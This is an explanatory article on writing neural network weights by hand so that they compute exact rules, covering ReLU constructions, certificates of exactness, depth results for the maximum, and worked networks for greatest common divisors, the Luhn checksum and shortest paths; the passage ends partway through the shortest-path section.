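# Setting a neural network's weights by hand to compute an exact rule, and when that makes the network interpretable

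## What it means to write a network's weights and to call the result exact

A neural network is a formula that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through many similar small steps, each performed by a unit. A unit multiplies each number it receives by its own fixed number, called a weight, adds the products and another fixed number, called a bias, and applies a simple function, the activation function, to the total. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, bias b and activation function σ, its output is σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Older papers subtract a threshold, which is equivalent to adding a bias of the opposite sign. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

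Units form layers. The first layer receives the input, each later layer receives the outputs of the one before it, and the last layer, which often has no activation function, produces the network's output. Every layer except the last is a hidden layer. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, add an operation called attention, which computes, for each position in a sequence, a weighted average of values at other positions. The network computes the proportions of that average for each input by comparing numbers at that position with numbers at the others.

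Once the architecture is fixed, only the weights and biases (often just called "the weights") remain to be chosen. An optimiser usually chooses them, most often by gradient descent. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The result is a trained network. But a weight is only a number in a formula, so someone who knows what the formula should compute can set it directly. In a written network, a person, a compiler (a program that turns source code in a small language into weights) or, more recently, a language model sets the weights directly, with no training on examples. The network's specification is the rule it is meant to compute, stated independently of the network.

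### Absolute value, in full

Take the absolute value of x as the specification. The network has one input, a hidden layer of two ReLU units with weights 1 and −1 and no biases, and an output unit that adds the two results:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

At x = 3 the hidden units give relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0, which sum to 3. At x = −2 they give relu(−2) = 0 and relu(2) = 2, which sum to 2. Both answers are correct, but they prove very little, because the straight line (x + 12)/5, a network with one weight and one bias, gives the same two answers. At x = 0 that line returns 2.4, but the absolute value is 0.

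The sum equals |x| for every real number, which can be proved by considering two cases. If x is zero or positive, the first unit returns x and the second returns 0, so the sum is x. If x is negative, the first unit returns 0 and the second returns −x, so the sum is −x. The result is also exact in the computer's arithmetic, because changing a sign and adding zero involve no rounding.

The same two units also appear in larger constructions. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a transformer that finds greatest common divisors. The transformer follows an old form of Euclid's algorithm, which replaces a pair of numbers A and B with |A − B| and the smaller of the two until one of them reaches zero. Since |A − B| is relu(A − B) + relu(B − A), ReLU units can carry out a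 step of the algorithm, and the network repeats a block of three such units 1,000 times.

### Logic wired by hand

The practice is older than training. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or stays silent. It fires when enough of its exciting inputs fired one time step earlier and none of its inhibiting inputs did. They drew small nets for OR, AND and AND NOT, and one that delays a signal, and proved that nets assembled from these pieces can compute every logical expression made from the same operations. Their example was the illusion that a cold object touching the skin for a moment can feel hot. They first wrote down when each neuron must fire. The "heat" neuron must fire if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and was silent two steps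 ago. The "cold" neuron must fire if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They then built the net from the innermost bracket of each expression outward. The method cannot build a net for any rule that is true when all the inputs are silent, because a unit that nothing excites never fires.

In the 1990s, Towell and Shavlik returned to the construction as a way to prepare a network for training. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, they translated a set of if-then rules into a network with one unit per conclusion. For the rule "A if B, C and D, and not E", the unit for A receives weight ω from each of B, C and D, and weight −ω from E. Its threshold is 5ω/2, so its total input exceeds the threshold only when all the rule's conditions hold. They used ω = 4. They credited the translation to McCulloch and Pitts and to the logician Stephen Kleene, and claimed as new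 only the next step, in which they added spare connections with weights near zero and trained the whole network on examples.

One of their tests concerned promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The rules came from the biological literature and matched none of the 53 promoters in a set of 106 sequences. After training, the network made fewer errors on held-out sequences than any of six methods that learned from examples alone. The written weights were faithful to the rules, but the rules were poor, so it helped that training could move away from them. Exactness concerns only whether a network follows its specification, not whether the specification is right about the world.

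### Four claims about correctness

A network is exact if it gives the specified output on every input in a stated set, called its domain. People say that a network "computes" a rule when they have established any one of four different things.

The weakest claim of exactness is that the network was correct on a test sample. Mehta and colleagues had one language model write networks for 13 algorithmic tasks, twice each, and all 26 scored 100% on 2,000 new examples. They warn that a perfect score does not guarantee correct outputs on all inputs, and that the divisor test used only three-digit numbers. The pair 5,000 and 1 would need about 5,000 subtractions, but the network has only 1,000 blocks. To measure how much a sample can miss, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, altered single weights in written networks that they had already proved exact. Random tests of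 20,000 inputs did not detect 42 of the 567 alterations that destroyed exactness.

Their shortest-path network is a clearer example. It takes a graph, a set of points joined by edges of length 1 to 5, and returns each point's distance from a source. It passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but it gives wrong answers for distances of 4,097 or more. More tests on graphs of that size would not have revealed the error, because a shortest path through 200 points has at most 199 edges and so a length of at most 995.

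A stronger claim is that the network is correct on every input in a finite domain. A finite check can prove this, and such a check or proof is called a certificate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified a network for the Luhn checksum, the rule that catches mistyped card numbers, on all 10¹⁶ strings of sixteen digits. They showed that the network's internal sums can reach only 145 distinct states as the digits come in, and checked those states instead of running the network on every string. For an 8-bit arithmetic unit, they tested all 327,680 possible inputs.

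Some rules apply to inputs of any size, so it is impossible to check every input. The proof must instead show that one step of the computation is right whatever came before it, which makes any number of steps right too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have such a certificate for a network that marks genes in DNA sequences of every length. The shortest-path network also has a certificate for graphs of every size, but it guarantees an exact answer only where the distance is at most 4,096.

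Finally, a network may be approximately correct, and this claim can be made precise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that their written network for the 2024 US federal income tax schedule stays within $1.90 of the true tax at every income from zero to two million dollars. Like a certificate of exactness, the bound covers the whole domain, but it allows an error.

### What the universal approximation theorem gives

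The theorem that neural networks are "universal approximators" guarantees only that some network approximates a given continuous function, not that any network computes it exactly. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and an S-shaped activation function, one that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. For any continuous function f on the unit cube (all inputs between 0 and 1) and any positive tolerance ε, there is such a network G with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in the cube. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) extends the result to any closed and bounded set of inputs and to nearly any activation function that is not a polynomial, including ReLU. Polynomials fail because adding up polynomials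 of degree k never gives one of higher degree.

The theorem starts with a chosen tolerance and then guarantees a network that meets it. A smaller tolerance calls for another network, perhaps a much larger one, and the theorem does not guarantee that any of these networks has zero error. Cybenko wrote that to demand exact representation of a given continuous function "is asking for too much". The theorem covers only inputs in the bounded set, so it cannot support a claim about arbitrarily large inputs. It also puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights; *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), a tutorial, notes that its construction might need exponentially many hidden units. Cybenko's proof is by contradiction and does not provide weights that a builder could copy.

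*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) starts with an algorithm already broken down into a circuit of elementary operations and uses a small ReLU network to perform each operation. On a digital computer, where numbers can take only finitely many values, the resulting network reproduces the circuit exactly. When the inputs are arbitrary real numbers, the network in general only approximates the circuit.

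### Exact outputs and exact decisions

Many networks end by picking the option with the highest score or rounding the output to the nearest whole number. This decision can be exact, meaning right on every input in the domain, even when the numerical outputs it is based on are slightly off.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' network for reading Roman numerals is exact only after rounding. Some of its weights, such as 0.01, cannot be stored exactly in binary, so its output is seldom an exact integer. But for the numerals from 1 to 3,999, the error never exceeds 0.0088. Rounding to the nearest integer corrects any error below 0.5, so the rounded output is always right for these numerals.

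With rounding, the approximation theorem also guarantees that, for any rule assigning whole numbers to a finite set of inputs, there is a network that computes the rule exactly. Some continuous function passes through those values, and a network that approximates it to within less than one half gives the right values once its outputs are rounded. The theorem does not give the network's weights or a useful limit on its size. The argument fails where the inputs vary continuously, because a continuous network cannot jump at the border between two classes. Cybenko noted that such a network must misclassify some points there.

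The difference matters to a builder when one network feeds another. Towell and Shavlik's units use a smooth S-shaped activation function, and with ω = 4 a unit whose conditions are only just met outputs about 0.88 where the rule would give 1. That is good enough if the cut-off is one half. But suppose another unit requires five such conclusions at once. It receives 5 × 4 × 0.88 = 17.6, which is below its threshold of 18, so it outputs about 0.4 even though all five conclusions are true. A larger ω fixes this case by pushing the outputs closer to 0 and 1. The problem doesn't arise with exact outputs, because the next layer receives the specified values.

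Anyone who claims that a network decides exactly should specify how it handles ties and whether its arithmetic is exact. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) observes that a network whose outputs are all 0 or 1 will very often have no single largest output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found ties in 33 of the 694 positions that arose for their tic-tac-toe network; they followed every tied move and found no losses in 1,264 games. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* assumes that its networks compute exactly, and warns that an activation function such as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) requires specifying whether the machine computes it exactly or approximately.

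### Why interpretability researchers care

Training produces weights but no explanation of them. Mehta and colleagues connect this opacity with concerns about safety and regulation, and with the needs of sciences whose purpose is explanation. Most work on the problem is post-hoc interpretation, in which researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. In an early example, Towell and Shavlik tried to extract rules from their networks after training. They judged this extremely difficult for networks in general and somewhat easier for those that had started as rules. The alternative is a network that is interpretable by construction, with parts whose meanings are known from the start. In the absolute-value network, for example, one hidden unit holds the positive part of x and the other holds the negative part. Written networks are the clearest candidates for this kind of interpretability,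 and they can also be used to check post-hoc methods against known answers. But not every written network is easy to read. The one for the Luhn checksum has 21,360 non-zero parameters, and although its hidden units repeat a single row of weights, this helps only readers who notice the pattern.

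## Choosing an architecture that can hold the rule exactly

A rule is expressible in an architecture if some setting of the weights computes it exactly. Whether a rule is expressible depends on the type of unit, the number of layers and units, and the domain of inputs. The same rule can be expressible on the whole numbers from 0 to 9 but not on the whole interval between 0 and 9, so a builder has to settle the domain before choosing the units.

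### ReLU units and piecewise linear rules

A function is continuous piecewise linear if it has no jumps and its input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, on each of which it is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The absolute value and the maximum of several numbers are examples. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* that ReLU networks can compute every such function exactly, and no others.

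Every finite ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, because adding such functions gives another one, and applying ReLU only creates new boundaries where its input changes sign. Conversely, ReLU networks can compute every continuous piecewise linear function. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that any such function of n inputs is a sum of terms with plus or minus signs, each the maximum of at most n + 1 linear formulas. ReLU units can compute these maxima because max(a, b) = a + relu(b − a).

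With a single input, a builder can read the weights off the graph. *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (2024) gives the formula, for a function g whose slope changes at the points t₁ < … < tₘ:

g(t) = c − a₀ relu(t₁ − t) + a₁ relu(t − t₁) + … + aₘ relu(t − tₘ)

Here c is the value at t₁, a₀ and a₁ are the slopes just left and right of t₁, and each later a is the change of slope at its point. For example, the function that clips x to the range from 0 to 1 has slope 0, then 1, then 0 again, so the formula gives relu(x) − relu(x − 1). Arora and colleagues showed that a function with p pieces needs either p − 1 or p units in one hidden layer. Clipping needs p − 1, since it has three pieces and uses two units, but the absolute value needs two units for its two pieces.

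### Why x² is out of reach on an interval

No ReLU network, whatever its size, can equal x² on a whole interval. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of finitely many straight pieces, but no stretch of the x² curve is straight, because its slope, 2x, is different at every point.

They can agree at separate points. On the whole numbers from 0 to 9, nine units are enough:

x² = relu(x) + 2 relu(x − 1) + 2 relu(x − 2) + … + 2 relu(x − 8)

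At x = 3 this gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, and at x = 9 it gives 81. At x = 2.5 it gives 6.5, but the square is 6.25.

On a piece from a to a + h, the straight line through the curve's two end points lies above x² by (x − a)(a + h − x), which is largest in the middle, at h²/4. With n equal pieces on the interval from 0 to 1, the largest error is 1/(4n²), which agrees with the figure in *High Dimensional Time Series Regression Models* (2023) for n a power of two. Since every line lies above the curve, lowering the whole graph by 1/(8n²) halves the largest error to 1/(8n²), but the network then no longer matches x² at the joins. No function made of n straight pieces does better, because at least one piece has length 1/n or more, and even the best line over that length is off by at least 1/(8n²) somewhere. An error below one thousandth takes 12 pieces, and one below one millionth takes 354.

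Adding layers lets a network produce many linear pieces with few units. The "tent" function 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Applying it m times in a row, each time to the previous output, gives a sawtooth with 2ᵐ⁻¹ teeth. Subtracting a quarter of the first tent from x, then a sixteenth of the second sawtooth, and so on, gives the piecewise-linear interpolation of x² with 2ᵐ pieces after m steps. Ten steps, with a few units each, reduce the error to about 0.00000024, but no finite number of steps reduces it to zero.

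### On a finite domain, the question is size

The method used for the whole numbers works for any rule on a finite domain. If the rule has several inputs, a weighted sum can first give each combination its own number, as 10a + b does for two digits. A piecewise linear function can then map each of these numbers to the correct output. The multiplication table for two digits has 100 entries, so a network needs at most 99 hidden units to compute it.

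The obstacle is the table's size, which for the Luhn checksum on sixteen digits would be 10¹⁶ entries, hundreds of billions of times the number of parameters in the written network. Spreading the table over more layers reduces the number of units but not the number of stored weights. According to *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026), one hidden layer needs a unit for each listed point, while two hidden layers can fit N² points with a number of units proportional to N. There are still about N² connections between those two layers. Large savings come from structure in the rule.

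### How many layers the maximum needs

The maximum of n numbers is the standard test of depth, because Wang and Sun's result implies that a network that can compute maxima can also compute every continuous piecewise linear function. The obvious method is to take the maximum of each pair of numbers, then of each pair of results, and so on, which uses log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. In 2021 Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no ReLU network could compute the maximum with fewer.

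The conjecture was wrong. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three. Their formula is half of a sum of nine terms, five with a plus sign and four with a minus sign. A typical term is

P₁ = max( max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) )

in which the first layer takes the inner maxima and the second takes the outer one. If x₅ is the largest input, all nine terms equal 2x₅, and five minus four of them leaves 2x₅. If x₁ is the largest, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other eight terms cancel in pairs. The remaining cases follow by symmetry. By nesting the formula, they reached log₃(n − 2) + 1 hidden layers, rounded up, for n numbers.

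In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues settled the general question in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proving that two hidden layers suffice for every continuous piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs. Mukherjee and Basu had already shown that one hidden layer cannot compute even the maximum of three numbers, so two is the minimum that works for all such functions. The two-layer proof adds and subtracts many functions of the form relu(linear formula + sum of ReLUs), each of which has two hidden layers, until only functions that vary in fewer dimensions remain, and then repeats the argument on those. The paper gives two versions of the proof, and Claude translated one into the language of the proof checker Lean.

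For someone building a network, though, one drawback of the theorem is the size of the network it gives. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, simplified the construction and gave explicit widths; for ten inputs, his formula puts about 1.25 trillion units in the second layer. A tournament for ten inputs uses 31 units in four layers. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves only that a two-layer network's width must be at least about n²/8 for n inputs, so much smaller two-layer networks may exist. For six inputs, Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, found a network with 17 and 41 units in its two layers that a reader can verify on paper. The tournament for six inputs has 17 units in total, over three layers.

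The other drawback concerns the weights, which computers usually store as binary fractions (whole numbers divided by a power of two). The fraction 1/3 can't be written this way. *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (Averkov, Hojny and Merkert, 2025) proves that a network with binary-fraction weights needs at least log₃ n hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. The proof extends an argument by Haase, Hertrich and Loho for whole-number weights, in which each function corresponds to a geometric solid. If a network with whole-number weights has k hidden layers, all faces of its solid with dimension 2ᵏ or more have even volume in suitable units, but the solid for the maximum has volume 1. Allowing division by 2 destroys evenness but preserves divisibility by 3, so the same argument works for binary fractions with 3 in place of 2. For ten or eleven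 inputs, binary fractions therefore require at least three hidden layers, and Bakaev and colleagues' construction achieves three using only denominators that are powers of two.

For fewer than ten inputs, the known results are incomplete. Myrisiotis's network uses multiples of 1/6, which a computer would have to round. Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, showed that multiples of 1/2 are enough for six inputs, but left open whether a two-layer network for seven inputs can avoid dividing by 3. The tournament's weights are all 1, −1 or 0, which need no rounding, and it is the sensible choice unless something other than size limits the depth.

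### Threshold units and lookup tables

A threshold unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set threshold and 0 otherwise. Networks of such units can compute every Boolean function, meaning every rule that takes n bits and returns one bit. The network has one hidden unit for each row of the rule's truth table whose answer is 1. That unit has weight 1 from every input bit that is 1 in the row and weight −1 from every input bit that is 0, and its threshold is the number of 1s among that row's input bits. Any wrong bit lowers the sum below the threshold, so the unit outputs 1 only for its own row. The output unit returns 1 if any hidden unit does.

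For example, the row 1, 0, 1 has weights 1, −1 and 1 and a threshold of 2. The input 1, 0, 1 gives a sum of 2, while the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1 each give a sum of 1.

ReLU units do the same job on bits. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, writes AND of k bits as relu(x₁ + … + xₖ − (k − 1)) and NOT as relu(1 − x). The constant 1 in NOT makes the unit active when its input is 0, which McCulloch and Pitts's neurons could not be. Only one row of a truth table can match at a time, so the output can add up the hidden units.

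The drawback of a table is its size, since n inputs give 2ⁿ rows. A builder who lists only the rows with the rarer answer, reversing the output if necessary, may still need half of them. Checking whether the number of 1s in 20 bits is odd takes 524,288 hidden units this way, but it can also be done with 20 threshold units. Unit k fires if at least k of the bits are 1, and the output unit adds these results with alternating signs. With three bits on, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. Similarly, a table for adding two 16-bit numbers has over four billion rows, but a chain of 16 one-bit adders, of the kind Bates builds from AND and NOT, computes the same sums.

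Most Boolean functions have no such shortcut, because they far outnumber the settings of any small network. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ Boolean functions of n bits, but an architecture with W weights of b bits each has at most 2 to the power bW settings, so it cannot represent them all unless bW is at least 2ⁿ. With 30 input bits and 32-bit weights, that requires more than 33 million weights. The rules people want to write down are usually exceptions, because a rule that can be stated briefly tends to have a small circuit.

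With real-valued inputs, threshold units can jump at a cut-off, but ReLU units can't. If the inputs to the test are whole numbers, ReLU units can produce the same outputs. The expression relu(x − k + 1) − relu(x − k) is 0 up to k − 1 and 1 from k onward. It is wrong only between k − 1 and k, where no input falls. Averkov and colleagues cite a result of Khalife and others that two hidden layers are enough for everything threshold networks can compute.

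### Products and polynomials

A single unit that multiplies two of its inputs can compute x² exactly for every real number x. Units that square their input can also be combined to multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Since a polynomial is built from finitely many additions and multiplications, networks with either kind of unit can compute every polynomial exactly. Mis, Lassas and de Hoop (2025), in *Semialgebraic Neural Networks*, explain that if ReLU units are added, the functions these networks can compute are exactly those formed by taking finitely many maxima and minima of polynomials. The Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture, still open when they wrote, is that these include every continuous function made of polynomial pieces.

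These networks still can't compute division or roots exactly. The function 1/x is not a polynomial on any interval, so they fail on it for the same reason that ReLU networks fail on x². Mis and colleagues get around this by having the network define a differential equation whose solution ends at the desired value. Their networks can represent every bounded function built from arithmetic, roots and if-statements with polynomial conditions, including functions with jumps. But the theorem is about the equation's exact solution. A computer solves the equation in small steps, so its answer is generally approximate. A builder who needs only one division may do better to add a division unit to the architecture, though training such units raises separate problems.

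### Selecting one item with attention

Many rules require a transformer to fetch the value at one particular position. Attention gives each of T positions a score and converts the scores into weights by the softmax formula, in which position j receives

e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_T))

Softmax exponentiates each score, so when two or more positions are unmasked, each gets a weight strictly between 0 and 1. It can average T positions exactly, because equal scores give each a weight of 1/T. When it selects one position, though, the output also includes a little of every other unmasked value.

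A proof of exactness has to bound the leak and then remove it. Suppose the right position's score exceeds every other by at least a margin γ. The others then receive at most (T − 1)e^(−γ) of the weight between them. If the values are bits and this leak is at most one quarter, the result lies within one quarter of the right bit, and two ReLU units restore it exactly:

relu(2x − ½) − relu(2x − 3/2)

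This returns 0 for every x up to ¼ and 1 for every x from ¾ upward.

The guarantee depends on length. With a margin of 10 it covers up to 5,507 positions. At 100,000 positions, if all the others trail by exactly 10, the right one gets only 18% of the weight, and the network reads mostly noise. A fixed margin therefore gives exactness up to some maximum length and no further. Bates multiplies the scores by 9,999, where each score counts the matching bits of two binary addresses, so the margin is at least 9,999 and the limit on length is beyond any practical sequence. (On an actual machine a leak that small rounds to zero.)

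Theorists often assume hard attention instead, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score. Selection is then exact however small the gap between the top scores, but tied positions share the weight. Bates notes that in an early construction by Pérez and others, ties produce fractions such as 1/t, which need more digits as the sequence grows. Wei, Chen and Ma avoided this by giving every position a binary address, so that the right match is unique. The addresses need only one more bit each time the sequence doubles in length.

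### Recurrent networks and unlimited precision

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step and takes its own previous outputs as inputs, so it can run for as long as a computation takes. In papers from 1992 and 1995, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that such networks can carry out every algorithm, because they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which has a finite list of instructions and an unlimited tape.

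A network has a fixed number of units, so the unlimited memory has to go somewhere. Siegelmann and Sontag put it in the digits of a single unit's output. In Bates's version, a stack of bits (a list that grows and shrinks at one end) is a number v between 0 and 1, and an empty stack is 0. Three operations are enough to use it:

- Pushing a bit a onto the stack replaces v with (v + 2a + 1)/4.
- Clipping 4v − 2 to the range from 0 to 1 reads the top bit.
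- Popping that bit replaces v with 4v − 2a − 1.

Pushing 1 onto an empty stack gives 3/4, and pushing 0 on top of it gives 7/16. Popping that 0 returns the value to 3/4. The value is always below 1/2 when the top bit is 0 and at least 3/4 when it is 1, and this gap lets a continuous unit read the bit without error. Two such stacks can replace the tape, one for each side of the current position.

Every push adds two binary digits to v, and the theorem assumes that the unit holds them all. A float32 number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for a stack of 12 bits but not 13. Adding units raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A network with N units of b bits each has at most 2 to the power bN states, so on long enough inputs, two situations that the algorithm keeps apart must put the network in the same state. For example, no such network can check whether brackets nested to any depth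 are balanced, because it has too few states to count every depth.

Transformers can store the memory in a record of past steps. In Wei, Chen and Ma's construction, which Bates also implements, each number needs only fixed precision, but the network adds a vector to its record at every step and looks up what it last wrote at each place on the tape. For a machine that checks balanced brackets within 100 steps, each vector has 59 entries. Li and Wang fixed both the precision and the number of weights, so only the length of the record grows. In each case, computing the rule exactly on inputs of every size requires some unlimited resource, so an actual machine is exact only up to a size that the builder can calculate.

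### Which unit for which rule

The table assumes exact arithmetic except where it mentions precision. For rules about sequences, the fourth column refers to sequences up to a fixed length.

| Rule | Suitable unit | Finite domain | Bounded interval or length | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous piecewise linear, such as a maximum | ReLU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Polynomial, such as x² or xy | Product or square | Yes, also with ReLU | Yes, but not with ReLU alone | Yes, but not with ReLU alone |
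| Steps at fixed cut-offs | Threshold | Yes, also with ReLU | Yes | Yes, if there are finitely many steps |
| Boolean function of n bits | Threshold or ReLU | Yes, with up to about 2ⁿ⁻¹ units | Does not apply | Same as finite domain |
| Division or roots | Division or root unit, or a differential equation | Yes, from a table | Yes with the unit; otherwise only if the equation is solved exactly | Same, but the equation covers bounded functions only |
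| Copying one item from a sequence | Attention | Yes | Yes; softmax needs a margin and rounding | Hard attention with growing addresses; not softmax with a fixed margin |
| Any algorithm that always halts | Recurrent | Yes | Yes, if the precision covers the memory used | Only with unlimited precision |

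## Writing the weights of feedforward, recurrent and graph networks

Someone setting a network's weights by hand starts from a procedure that computes the rule. They decide how to encode the input as numbers and what each number inside the network will mean. Then they write each step of the procedure as weighted sums followed by ReLU, and choose output weights that turn the last set of numbers into the answer.

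The second decision determines most of the others. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) translates graph algorithms into weights, starting by giving each variable of the algorithm its own place in a list of numbers. For a shortest-path algorithm, the list at each node holds its distance from the source, a flag for whether the search has reached it, the time, and an identity number. Once each place has a meaning, each line of the algorithm fixes particular weights.

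A quantity that the rule adds or compares, such as a length, can enter the network as a single number. A symbol, such as a digit on a bank card or a letter of DNA, usually works better as a one-hot code, which has one input for each possible symbol and sets the input for the actual symbol to 1 and the rest to 0. A single weighted sum can then look up the symbol's value in any table, because the weight from each input is the table's entry for that symbol. If digits entered as single numbers instead, most tables would need extra ReLU units.

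### A greatest common divisor from three units

The divisor network by Mehta and colleagues repeatedly replaces (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). This preserves the greatest common divisor, because every number that divides both A and B also divides their difference, and every number that divides the difference and the smaller of A and B also divides the larger.

The state consists of the two numbers A and B, which are never negative. Three hidden units are enough for the step, and one set of weights that works is

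p = relu(A − B), q = relu(B − A), r = relu(B)

new A = p + q

new B = r − q

As in the absolute-value network, p + q is |A − B|. Since B is never negative, r equals B. q is the amount by which B exceeds A, or 0 if it doesn't, so r − q is the smaller of the two numbers. Every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and there are no biases.

Here is the network's run on 252 and 105:

| Step | p | q | r | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
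| Start | | | | 252 | 105 |
| 1 | 147 | 0 | 105 | 147 | 105 |
| 2 | 42 | 0 | 105 | 42 | 105 |
| 3 | 0 | 63 | 105 | 63 | 42 |
| 4 | 21 | 0 | 42 | 21 | 42 |
| 5 | 0 | 21 | 42 | 21 | 21 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 7 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0 |

From then on the pair stays at (21, 0), so the network needs no test for when to stop. It can run for a fixed number of steps and return A.

A thousand steps are enough for any two positive whole numbers up to 999. Each step changes the sum of A and B to |A − B| + min(A, B), which equals the larger of the two, so the sum is at most 999 after the first step. While both numbers are positive, each further step lowers the sum by the smaller number, which is at least 1. If both are still positive after k steps, their sum is therefore at most 1,000 − k. That sum is also at least 2, so k is at most 998. By step 999, one number is zero and the other is the greatest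 common divisor. The zero first appears in A's place, after a step in which A and B are equal, and one more step swaps the pair.

The inputs 999 and 1 use all thousand steps, reaching (1, 1) after 998, (0, 1) after 999 and (1, 0) after 1,000. With 1,000 and 1, the network stops one step short, at (0, 1), and returns 0 instead of 1. With 5,000 and 1, it returns 4,000.

The number of steps the network needs depends on the sum of the quotients in the ordinary division form of Euclid's algorithm, so large inputs are not a problem in themselves. Dividing 252 by 105, then 105 by 42, then 42 by 21 gives the quotients 2, 2 and 2, and the network takes six steps plus one for the swap. The pair 252,000 and 105,000 also takes seven steps, because every number in the run is a thousand times larger. A caller could add up the quotients to recognise pairs that need more than a thousand steps.

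A better procedure gives a shorter network. The most compact divisor network that Mehta and colleagues describe has 12 rounds of four "folds". A fold replaces A with its distance from the nearest multiple of sB if A is at most 2sB, and otherwise subtracts 2sB from A. Both operations preserve the greatest common divisor. Over the four folds of a round, s is 64, 16, 4 and then 1, and the last fold also swaps A and B. Four ReLU units perform each fold by reversing the slope of the output at sB/2, sB, 3sB/2 and 2sB.

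On 252 and 105, the first two folds change nothing. The third replaces 252 with its distance from 420, which is 168, and the fourth replaces 168 with its distance from 210, which is 42. After the swap the pair is (105, 42), and two more rounds give (42, 21) and (21, 0). Further rounds only swap the two numbers, so the network returns their sum, A + B. According to its description, it is correct on all of the million pairs of three-digit inputs. It is much shorter than the subtractive version, but a reader has to understand the fold before the weights make sense.

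### Reading a checksum with a comb

The Luhn rule for a sixteen-digit card number doubles every second digit, starting with the first, and adds the two digits of any result above 9. In the doubled positions, the digits 0 to 9 therefore contribute 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the other digits contribute their own value. The number is valid if the contributions add up to a multiple of 10.

With one-hot inputs, one weighted sum S computes this total exactly. For example, the weight on the input for "the first digit is 7" is 5. Each contribution is at most 9, so S is a whole number from 0 to 144, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had to check 145 states.

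The network must then detect whether S is a multiple of 10. One cut-off can't do this, because the right answer changes from yes to no and back many times as S grows. Three ReLU units make a narrow bump around any whole number k:

relu(S − k + 1) − 2 relu(S − k) + relu(S − k − 1)

This equals 1 at S = k and 0 at every other whole number. Bumps at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 140 form a "comb" with 15 teeth, made from 45 units. The card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 has the total 8 + 7 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 30, so the tooth at 30 returns 1 and the others return 0. Changing the last digit to 2 raises the total to 31, so every tooth returns 0.

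All the units in the comb have the same input weights and differ only in their biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' network has 147 units, one for each breakpoint from −1 to 145, which is enough to put a tooth at any total. Each unit has 144 non-zero input weights, nine for each of the sixteen digits. In all, the network has 21,360 non-zero parameters: 21,168 input weights, 146 unit biases, 45 output weights and one output bias. A builder who wanted only the Luhn rule could delete the 102 units that the rule's teeth don't use.

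Other checksums multiply the digits by larger numbers. The builder can save units by reducing each contribution to its remainder before writing it as a weight. One scheme that Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated has eight digits and requires the total to be a multiple of 13. If the first digit is 1, it contributes 7 × 8 = 56, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 13, so the weight can be 4 instead. This changes the total only by multiples of 13, so it doesn't affect whether the total is a multiple of 13. The reduction lowers the largest possible total from 405 to 96, so the comb needs eight teeth instead of 32.

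### Shortest paths by passing messages

A graph network holds a few numbers at each point of a graph. In every round, each point receives a message from each of its neighbours, takes the sum, maximum or minimum of these messages, and uses the result to update its own numbers. All points use the same weights, so the same network can run on graphs of any size.

This suits the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths. Each point stores the length of the shortest path found so far. In every round, it adds each neighbour's stored length to the length of the edge between them, and replaces its own value with the smallest sum if that is shorter. After t rounds, each point has the length of the shortest path with at most t edges. A shortest path never needs to visit a point twice, so one round fewer than the number of points is enough.

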